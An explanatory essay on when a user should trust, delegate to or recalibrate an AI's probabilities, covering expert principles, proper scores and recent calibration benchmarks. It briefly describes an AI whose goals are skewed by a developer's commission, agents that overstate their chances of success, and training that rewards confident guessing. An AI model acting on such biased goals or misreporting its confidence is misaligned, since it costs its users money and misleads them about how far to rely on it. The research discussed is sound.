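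The other direction is less obvious. Suppose there is a decision in which the owner would rather always take some particular option than delegate. Define an option's *lead* as how much more it would pay than whatever the AI chooses. The owner's estimate of her preferred option's lead is positive. If the AI's estimate of that lead could never be positive, Total Trust has already failed. If it could be, find the largest estimate that the AI could have of any option's lead. The AI would choose that option whenever its estimate was this large, since a better-looking option would have an even larger lead. But when the AI chooses an option, that option's lead is zero. So if the owner learned that the AI's estimate had reached this positive number, her own estimate would be zero, and Total Trust would fail again. (The full proof also deals with ties.)

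Total Trust has to cover all quantities, not only yes-or-no questions. In *Evidence*, Dorst conjectured that trust on every proposition, including conditional ones, would suffice. Two of his later co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample with computational methods. In a shop version of their example, the owner gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possibilities, and a deal would earn her $29 in the first, lose $3 in the second and lose $13 in the third. She expects to lose $0.26, so she would turn it down. The AI would accept in every case, because it estimates a profit of $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60, depending on which possibility is actual. The owner can trust this AI about every proposition and still be right not to let it decide on the deal.

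Delegating to an AI is better than ignoring it, but reading its answer may be better still. If the backup cost only $5, the AI in the table would buy it even at 0.9, as the owner would at 0.5, so delegating would always cost her $5. If she read "90 percent", she could infer that the shipment would arrive and skip the backup, cutting her expected cost to $2.50. This requires her to know what the AI's answers indicate. Delegation makes more sense when she doesn't, or when there are too many decisions for her to check.

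### Trusting and accuracy

The second equivalence is that you totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect its estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every proper score. Proper scores work the same way for estimates as for probabilities. Because the result holds for one quantity at a time, it also applies to *local trust*, as when someone relies on a forecaster only about tomorrow's rain.

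The proof is easier to follow if we break proper scores into simpler parts. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 how to build proper scores for probabilities from penalties at different thresholds, and Catrin Campbell-Moore extended the method to estimates of any quantity. If the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of a threshold t, the forecaster receives a penalty equal to the distance between t and the true value. A score is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds. Equal weights produce half the squared error, which ranks forecasters just as the Brier score does.

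If the owner trusts the AI at every threshold, she expects it to do at least as well as she would at each one, and therefore on any weighted total. If her trust fails at some threshold, she expects to do better than the AI on a score that puts nearly all its weight there. For example, she and the AI disagree about whether the deal she would turn down has an expected value above zero. On a score that puts most of its weight close to zero, she expects a penalty of 1.082 for her own estimate and 1.107 for the AI's.

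An advantage on the Brier score alone is therefore not enough, because an AI can beat its user's average score and still be too confident for some of her decisions. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possibilities, to which the user assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If either of the first two is true, the expert assigns 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the third is true, it assigns the same probabilities as the user. She expects it to score at least as well as she does on every proposition. But given that it is at least 90 percent confident of the first possibility, she should be only 0.4 / 0.5 = 80 percent confident of it. She shouldn't let the expert spend $85 on a ticket that pays $100 if the first possibility is true, because she would expect to lose $5 whenever it bought one.

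Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that, on this view, expecting the expert to be more accurate would not guarantee Total Trust. They take their theorem as some support for allowing many measures.

Their proof scores one quantity at a time, whereas Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) scores all of an expert's opinions at once, using a measure developed by Jason Konek. An expert makes an error if it would accept a gamble that in fact loses money or refuse one that makes money. Its inaccuracy is the total amount lost or missed over all possible gambles, with some gambles weighted more heavily than others. Only the gambles on which the expert and the user disagree affect how their scores compare. If the user totally trusts the expert, she expects its verdict on each of these to be at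 least as good as her own. If her trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for others close to it, and if the score gives these enough weight, she will expect to be more accurate than the expert.

### Which modest experts qualify

An expert's self-doubt has to take a particular form for anyone to totally trust it. Dorst and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

1. Each set of probabilities that the expert might have is a weighted average of its informed version (what the expert would think on learning that this set was the expert's) and the other sets that the expert thinks might be the right ones.
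2. The user's credences are a weighted average of the sets that she thinks the expert might have.

In the table, the AI's 0.9 is a weighted average of its informed probability for arrival, 1, and its probability in the other case, 0.2, with weights of 0.875 and 0.125. The anti-expert fails because 0.1 can't be an average of 1 and 0.9.

With only two possibilities, as in the table, the conditions hold exactly when the AI's probability for arrival is at least as high if the shipment is going to arrive as if it isn't, and the owner's credence lies between those two probabilities. If she were already 95 percent confident of arrival, she shouldn't delegate to the AI in the table, because it is never that confident. It would always buy a $7 backup, while she expects to lose only $5 without one.

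With more possibilities, small differences in the AI's probabilities can determine whether anyone can totally trust it. Suppose the shipment is at the depot, the port or the factory. If it is at the depot or the factory, the AI gives 1/2 to the true location and 1/4 to each of the others. If it is at the port, the AI gives 1/2 to the port and splits the rest between the depot and the factory. An owner who thinks the three places equally likely can totally trust the AI if it gives 5/16 to the depot and 3/16 to the factory, but nobody can if it gives them 6/16 and 2/16. The AI's doubt consists in suspecting that one of its other two assessments is right, and neither of those favours the depot over the factory by more than two to one, so this doubt can't explain a split of three to one.

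We can use related results to test what an AI says about itself. If an expert that someone totally trusts is certain of something, it must also be certain that the expert is certain of it. So an AI that calls arrival certain but adds that its evidence may not support certainty doesn't qualify for total trust. Dorst also proves that if such an expert gives probability at least s to the evidence supporting a probability of at least t for some claim, its own probability for the claim must be at least s × t. Suppose an AI gives a shipment a 95 percent chance of arriving, but also gives a 40 percent chance that the evidence supports only 40 percent or less. It then gives a 40 percent chance that the evidence supports at least 60 percent for delay. Its probability for delay should therefore be at least 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, and its probability for arrival at most 76 percent.

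If a reply passes such tests, the owner shouldn't lower the number just because the AI admits it may be wrong. Bob's 0.82 already reflects his doubts, so lowering it would count them twice.

### The value of free evidence

The idea of judging opinions by the decisions they lead to is older than this debate. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, you should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before you decide. Whatever you learn, you can still choose the option you would have chosen without looking, and you will switch only if the evidence makes another seem better. The result covers only the effect of having the evidence, not other drawbacks of looking or the risk that you will misread what you find.

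Good's assumptions rule out modesty, since they make you certain of what your evidence supports. In *Evidence*, Dorst drops those assumptions. He treats whatever your evidence supports as the expert and asks whether you should expect the choices it supports to be better than a choice made without it. He proves that this requires trusting your evidence on every proposition. He also proves that such trust is enough when all your uncertainty about what the evidence supports comes from uncertainty about what the evidence is. The economist John Geanakoplos had proved in 1989 that evidence is valuable in exactly the same class of cases. Dorst reached that class from puzzles about self-doubt and only later discovered Geanakoplos's result.

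One might hope that an AI with more information would always be the better one to delegate to. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, has a small counterexample. Suppose a deal would earn $3, earn $9 or lose $6 in three equally likely possibilities, so that accepting it blindly is worth $2 on average. Two AI systems start from the same credences and condition on what they learn:

| What is actual | Less informed AI learns | Its choice earns | Better informed AI learns | Its choice earns |
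|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (+$3) | Nothing | $3 | Not the second | $0 |
| Second (+$9) | Not the first | $9 | The second | $9 |
| Third (−$6) | The third | $0 | The third | $0 |
| Average | | $4 | | $3 |

The better informed AI always learns at least as much as the other, but in the first possibility its extra information misleads it into refusing a good deal. It fails to infer from the absence of stronger evidence that the third possibility is false. Delegating to either system is better than accepting blindly, so the owner can reasonably trust both. But she would lose a dollar on average by switching to the one with more information.

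### Infinite possibilities and different goals

The equivalences assume finitely many possibilities. Weatherson shows that without this assumption they do not hold in general, and neither does Geanakoplos's theorem. His example for the theorem uses a number between 0 and 1. If the number is x, an AI learns only that it is at least x. The AI can then accept a bet that pays x if the number is greater than x and loses 1 otherwise. It assigns probability zero to the number being exactly x, so it accepts the bet and loses every time. The payoff jumps at x, and Weatherson leaves open whether the theorem holds when payoffs change smoothly. For a shop owner using rounded percentages to choose among a few options, a finite model is probably good enough.

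The assumption of shared goals is more important in practice. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop it in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* and ask when a person should still delegate every decision to an AI. They assume that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough. Under these assumptions, the person should delegate everything only if learning the AI's beliefs and goals would lead her to share its preferences between options, which in effect requires its goals to be almost the same as hers.

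Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the owner again regards an AI as an expert and thinks it equally likely to give 0.9 or 0.5, so her own credence is 0.7. But the AI treats every backup order as worth an extra $10, perhaps because its developer earns a commission. If a backup costs $25, the bias doesn't change the AI's choices, so she still gains by delegating. If it costs $55, she would decide to go without one, with an expected loss of $30. The AI would buy it when its probability is 0.5, because it treats the price as $45 and expects a loss of $50 without the backup. Delegating would therefore raise her expected cost to $32.50.

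Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI may face different decisions than its user would have. An AI with the authority to negotiate contracts could get the shop into disputes that the owner would never have risked. She could then do worse by delegating, even if she trusts its judgment on every question and it shares her goals. But if the AI can reach suppliers that she can't, she may do better with it even if its goals differ somewhat from hers.

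## What if the AI's probabilities are miscalibrated?

An AI can be certain what its own probabilities are and still get them systematically wrong. Suppose the shop owner has noticed that when the AI gives shipments a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, only 80 percent of them do. She shouldn't adopt the AI's probability as her own, but she can still take it into account.

### Recalibration

Let c(x) be your credence in an event given that the AI's stated probability for it is x:

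c(x) = P(A | the AI states x)

If you learn only that the AI states x, conditioning makes c(x) your new credence, whether the AI is a good or bad source. Matching is the special case in which c(x) = x. Briggs's D, the amount by which you expect the AI's probability to be too high, is x − c(x). *Recalibration* means replacing x with c(x).

Suppose the owner has kept a record of 100 shipments:

| AI's stated probability | Shipments | Arrived on time | Recalibrated probability |
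|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 10% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

This AI is overconfident, since its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. If the owner thinks the next shipment is like the earlier ones, and the record is long enough to rely on, she should be 80 percent confident when the AI's probability is 95 percent.

A table like this needs many cases for every number the AI might state. One shortcut is to assume that the distortion follows a simple curve. The log odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a common model assumes that:

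log odds of c(x) = α × log odds of x + β

If α is below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too cautious. β moves them all up or down. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits this curve to the judgments of 300 novices, who looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that the cells were cancerous. At the start their average α was a little under 0.3. If β is zero, the images that such a person rates 90 percent likely to show cancerous cells do so only about 65 percent of the time.

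The AI in that experiment was instead underconfident. The researchers had trained it on people's probability judgments, and although it classified about 94 percent of the images correctly, its probabilities were too cautious for that accuracy. Some participants saw these probabilities, others saw a recalibrated version, and the rest saw only the AI's verdicts. When they later judged images without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated, with an average α of about 0.55. The recalibrated probabilities matched the AI's accuracy better, but they did not reduce the novices' overconfidence.

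A badly calibrated AI can still provide perfect information. Suppose an AI states 60 percent for every shipment that will arrive on time and 40 percent for every one that will be late. Then c(0.6) = 1 and c(0.4) = 0, and an owner who has spotted the pattern can be certain about every shipment. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) mentions the extreme anti-expert, a predictor that gives 0 to everything that happens and 1 to everything that doesn't, so reversing its answers always gives the truth. But if an AI states 95 percent for every shipment, recalibration can't show which ones will be late, because it yields only the overall rate of on-time arrival.

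For some decisions, only the order of the probabilities matters. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system that predicts whether pupils in Wisconsin's public schools will graduate on time. Its probabilities don't match actual graduation rates, but pupils it labels "high risk" do graduate less often than the others. The schools act on the ranking alone, so Derr and his co-authors consider further calibration unnecessary there.

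### Does calibration justify matching?

Derr and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no events, calibration is formally equivalent to a version of the reflection principle. Calibration has the same form as the expert principle, except that it uses the actual distribution of cases instead of a person's credences.

Their summary, a slogan they call debatable, is that nature "trusts" a calibrated predictor. They warn that this doesn't make the people who receive the predictions trust them. It is unclear whether those people trust nature, and trust doesn't always pass along a chain.

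The warning matters because the owner needs a credence about a single shipment, and a frequency describes a whole group of them. Even if she knows that 80 percent of the shipments in some group arrived, her credence that the next one will arrive should be 80 percent only if nothing she knows sets it apart from the group.

It may also be unclear which group to use. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the 87 percent risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actor Angelina Jolie. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Other doctors might have put her in a different group and arrived at a different number, and both could be correct frequencies for their groups. Höltgen writes that calibration lets you know how many events will occur "without telling you which ones".

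Calibration can be enough if you face many similar decisions. Höltgen shows that if predictions are calibrated within each set of cases that have the same stakes, then choosing by expected value produces the best total. The condition about stakes is essential. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 shipments a 90 percent chance of arriving, and 90 arrive. If the ten that don't arrive are the most valuable, the owner will lose far more than she calculated, even though the AI was calibrated overall.

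An AI's confidence that it is calibrated doesn't show that it is. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a result by the statistician A. P. Dawid that a forecaster who updates by conditioning is almost certain, by its own probabilities, to be calibrated in the long run. This is true even if the forecaster's starting assumptions are absurd.

### A forecaster to trust but not to match

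Suppose the owner follows a rain forecaster who only ever gives one of four probabilities. This is what she expects over 120 days:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Owner's credence in rain, given this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| 0% | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Before hearing the forecast, her credence in rain is 48/120, or 40 percent. If she learns only that the forecast is at least 75 percent, it rises to 27/36, or 75 percent. But if she learns that the forecast is 75 percent, her credence should be 70 percent. This happens because the forecaster is a little overconfident when she isn't certain, and it can happen even if the forecaster has no doubts about her own probabilities.

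The owner can't match this forecaster, but she has *local trust* in the forecaster about rain. Local trust restricts Total Trust to particular questions and adds the corresponding condition for "at most". Given a forecast of at least 25 percent, the owner's credence in rain is 48/106, or about 45 percent. Given a forecast of at most 25 percent, it is 21/84, or exactly 25 percent. Both conditions also hold at the other thresholds.

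Now suppose she can open an umbrella stall for the day, which earns $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The stall is worth opening only if the probability of rain is above 72 percent. She has three ways to decide:

- If she relies on her credence of 40 percent, she never opens the stall and earns nothing.
- If she delegates to the forecaster, the stall opens on the 36 days with a forecast of 75 or 100 percent. It rains on 27 of them, so she earns 27 × $28 − 9 × $72 = $108, an average of $0.90 over the 120 days.
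- If she reads the forecast and acts on her updated credence, she opens only when the forecast is 100 percent. She earns 6 × $28 = $168, an average of $1.40.

Matching the AI's probabilities would earn her no more than delegating to it, because she would open the stall at 75 percent as well. As with a modest AI, someone can have good reason to delegate to an overconfident AI but not to match its probabilities.

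The advantage of delegating over ignoring doesn't depend on these payoffs. Suppose the stall is worth opening when the probability of rain is at least t. The forecaster opens it when her forecast is at least t. Local trust means that the owner's credence in rain, given such a forecast, is also at least t. Given a forecast below t, the owner's credence is at most t. So the owner can't expect to do better by always opening the stall or always keeping it closed. For questions with more than two answers, Dorst and colleagues say that willingness to delegate requires local trust, and conjecture that local trust is also enough.

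They also point out that if an expert is certain of her own probabilities, totally trusting her on every question amounts to matching her. The owner doesn't have to match the forecaster because her trust covers only rain. Take the claim "it will rain and today's forecast is 75 percent". A forecaster who knows her own forecast gives this claim a probability of 75 percent on days with that forecast and 0 on all other days. So if the owner learns that the forecaster's probability for it is at least 75 percent, she knows what the forecast is, and her own credence should be 70 percent, which means trust fails for this claim. If she could open the stall only on days with a 75 percent forecast, she would lose $2 a day on average by delegating. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) makes the general point that bets that look favourable by a forecaster's probabilities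 can't lose money in the long run if she is calibrated, but some do if she isn't.

### When overconfidence rules out delegation

Overconfidence also rules out delegation if, for some threshold t, your credence in the event is below t given a stated probability of at least t, or above t given a stated probability of at most t. You would then do better to make some decisions without the AI.

The rain forecaster only just passes. It rained on 21 of the 30 days with a 75 percent forecast, which is only 70 percent, but it also rained on all six days with a 100 percent forecast. Together, that makes 27 rainy days out of 36, or exactly 75 percent. If it had rained on only 18 of the 30 days with a 75 percent forecast, the owner's credence in rain given a forecast of at least 75 percent would be 24/36, or 67 percent. Delegating the decision about the stall would then cost her an average of $1.60 a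 day, and she would do better to keep it closed.

For an AI to deserve local trust, the highest probability it ever states must not be too high, and the lowest must not be too low. If events happen less often than its highest probability implies, no higher forecast can make up for the shortfall. The overconfident shipping AI fails the first condition, because only 80 percent of the shipments arrive when it states 95 percent.

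It may still be worth delegating some decisions to a miscalibrated AI. Suppose again that a late shipment costs $100 unless the owner has bought a backup. If the backup costs $25, she would buy it every time at her own credence of 60 percent that the shipment will be on time. The AI would skip it for shipments it puts at 95 percent and buy it for the rest. Only 80 percent of the shipments it puts at 95 percent arrive on time, so the expected loss on each is $20, and her average cost would fall to $23.50. If the backup costs $12, the AI would still skip it at 95 percent, because its probabilities imply an expected loss of only $5. The real expected loss is still $20, so her average cost would be $14.40, compared with $12 for always buying. The AI would make the same mistake in any decision whose cut-off lies between 80 and 95 percent.

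The owner can lose money by delegating to an underconfident AI, because some of its information goes unused. Suppose 60 percent of shipments arrive on time, and the AI states a 60 percent chance of on-time arrival for all of these and 40 percent for the others. It would buy the $25 backup every time, because neither number reaches the 75 percent cut-off. If she recalibrated its answers, she would buy the backup only for the late shipments, at an average cost of $10 per shipment.

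### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score mixes two things that recalibration separates. Suppose an AI states x for a group of events, of which a share c happen. By the same algebra that shows the score to be proper, the average penalty in the group is:

c(1 − c) + (x − c)²

The last term is zero if the AI is calibrated for this group. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), a researcher named Sanders was the first to split the score in this way. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the version most people now use, which also splits up the term c(1 − c):

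Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average of (x − c)² over all the forecasts. If b is the overall share of events that happen, resolution is the average of (c − b)², which measures how far the AI separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), and the AI has no influence on it. When 60 percent of shipments arrive, uncertainty is 0.24, and the systems compare as follows:

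| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident shipping AI | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| The same AI, recalibrated | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| States 60% if the shipment will arrive, 40% if not | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| States 0% if the shipment will arrive, 100% if not | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration error, because it then scores better than always forecasting the overall rate. The shipping AI narrowly passes this test, while the system that is always exactly wrong fails badly even though its resolution is as high as possible. The test therefore shows only whether to take the numbers at face value.

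Recalibration can eliminate the calibration error, but it can't add resolution, because it gives each group of shipments a better probability without dividing any group into safer and riskier shipments. Derr and colleagues prove that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of this kind would lower its expected squared error. A user who can recalibrate should therefore care more about an AI's resolution than about its calibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the same kind of split for proper scores in general, not just the Brier score.

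A calibrated AI may also be withholding information. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) observes that calibrated forecasts can be less informative than the truth. For example, if 60 percent of shipments arrive, an AI that knew exactly which ones would arrive could state 60 percent for every shipment and still be calibrated.

Even resolution doesn't settle which of two AI systems to use. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that two sets of judgments with equal resolution can favour opposite decisions at different cut-offs. Suppose half of 100 shipments will arrive on time. One system gives 20 of them a 100 percent chance of doing so and the rest 37.5 percent. Another gives 20 of them no chance and the rest 62.5 percent. Both systems are calibrated, and both have a resolution of 0.0625. If a backup costs $25, an owner with the first system can skip it for the 20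 safe shipments, while an owner with the second should buy it every time, so the forecasts don't help. If a backup costs $75, only the second system is useful, because its owner can buy backups for just the 20 shipments that are sure to be late.

The statistician David Blackwell showed that one calibrated source is at least as good as another for every decision if its probabilities are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. For example, one system might give every shipment in a group a probability of 60 percent, while the more informative system gives half of them 90 percent and the other half 30 percent.

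## How well calibrated are today's AI systems, and what can a track record prove?

To recalibrate an AI's probabilities, the shop owner needs to know how often its claims turn out to be true when it gives them a probability of 70 or 95 percent. Researchers have tested language models on exam questions, forecasts of real events and predictions of their own success. In 2026 the best AI forecasters did about as well as skilled humans, but language models were still badly overconfident about hard questions and their own work.

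### Exam questions

The best-known test of stated confidence is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. A model answers each question and states how confident it is, and a second model checks the answer against the key. The organisers group the answers by stated confidence and measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap.

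*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported low accuracy and poor calibration for the models of the time. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, the first models got less than 10 percent of the answers right and had calibration errors above 80 points. Wikipedia's article on the benchmark gives the leaderboard's figures for May 2026, some of which appear below. The last column shows the calibration error a model would have had if it had stated 100 percent confidence every time, which equals the share of questions it got wrong.

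| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 | 95 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly better than a model that was always certain. Its calibration error of 51 points means that its Brier score was at least 0.51², or about 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 50 percent to every answer.

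A model's calibration error falls when it gets more answers right, even if it still states 100 percent confidence in every answer. Greater knowledge alone could therefore account for most of the improvement since 2025. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 25 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50. By late 2026, the leader answered 55 percent correctly and had an error of 39, only a little below the 45 it would have had if it had always stated 100 percent. The runner-up's result is more encouraging, because it answered 46.5 percent correctly and had an error of 20, compared with the 53.5 it would have had by always stating 100 percent.

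The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, because the organisers accepted only questions that had defeated several leading models. Imagine a perfectly calibrated AI that states 80 percent for 1,000 answers and gets 200 of them wrong. On an exam of only those 200 questions, it would be 80 percent confident in every answer and always wrong. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes. The answer key has errors too. Wikipedia cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggesting that around 30 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident.

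On easy questions, a model can instead be underconfident. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that o3 answered 96.7 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly but was only 84 percent confident. A user who had learned from the exam to lower o3's confidence would have made it less accurate on these problems.

### Forecasts of real events

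ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers during training, as they may have with exam questions. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and automatically generates others, called dataset questions, from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. It compares the systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

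In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

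By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for current information. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would put it at least this far behind 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

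A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since almost any difference can go undetected in a small enough sample. The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, as the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. They answered none of the same questions as the newest models, so the institute has to adjust both sides' scores for question difficulty. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

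Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, is more sceptical in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved. At that point the best AI still had a Brier score of about 0.059 on market questions, against 0.039 for the superforecasters.

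Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI and human forecasters on the same questions over the same months. In its early 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the best bots into one team and the professionals into another. The bot team scored −1.25, where zero is a draw, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores between −8.9 and −17.7 for three earlier seasons, so the gap had not been shrinking steadily before it nearly disappeared.

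The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals each outscored every bot.

Metaculus also gave 65 of its own bots the same prompt, so they differed mainly in the underlying model. GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9 and GPT-5.2 with 8.6, though their confidence intervals overlapped. None of these bots reached the top ten of the main tournament, where developers entered more elaborate systems.

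On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his winning bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the Cup has only about fifty questions. Luck therefore matters a lot, and the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that enters AI forecasters in the Cup, likewise treats the recent results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

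Because forecasting scores combine calibration with resolution, a system could equal the superforecasters and still be somewhat overconfident.

### Agents predicting their own success

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Before handing over a task, a user might ask the agent how likely it is to succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the work. Some agents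 predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time.

An error of that size can be expensive. Suppose the shop owner gains $50 if a task is finished and loses $100 if it fails. With a 77 percent chance of success, she would gain an average of $15.50 per attempt, but with a 22 percent chance she would lose an average of $67. Barkan and his co-authors found that the models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, so the bad decisions came from the estimates.

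### Why training affects confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Its penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so this stage of training pushes token probabilities towards calibration.

Later stages of training can undo some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that turned it into an assistant, which included learning from human preferences. One reason may be that the systems used to grade answers in this kind of training reward confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that such systems tended to favour answers with a high confidence score attached, regardless of the answers'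 quality.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame for hallucination on how benchmarks are graded. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so to maximize its score it should always guess. Developers who select models by these scores will end up with models that guess when unsure.

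They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60 percent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, and would do better to say "I don't know".

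Other researchers reward the stated number itself. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q, with this reward:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier penalty for q

Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best by setting q equal to p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the reward still favors the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0 percent. In the paper's experiments, this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the models hadn't trained on, whereas ordinary training for right answers made calibration worse.

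Training may also help to explain why a model's written confidence differs from its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that for several models trained on human preferences, written confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that written confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five. Written confidence also depends on the prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues told agents to look for bugs in a piece of work before estimating whether it would succeed, the estimates were better calibrated than when they asked for an ordinary review.

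### What readers take from the wording

Many AI replies don't state a probability, so the user has to judge from the prose how confident to be. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, and with the share of answers that were right.

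People overestimated how reliable the model's answers were, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people overestimated the answers less and got better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

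So a well-calibrated model can still leave its readers overconfident. If the shop owner wants to use a record of the AI's calibration, she should ask the AI for a number in the same way that the people who compiled the record did.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose an AI states 80 percent for n shipments, and each really does have an 80 percent chance of arriving. The share that arrives will still vary by luck. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is:

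√(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.4 / √n

A common rule of thumb treats a gap of two standard errors as evidence of a real difference. If the forecasts are 80 percent and the true rate is 70 percent, the gap is 0.1. Setting 2 × 0.4 / √n equal to 0.1 gives n = 64, so it takes about 64 such forecasts for the gap to equal two standard errors.

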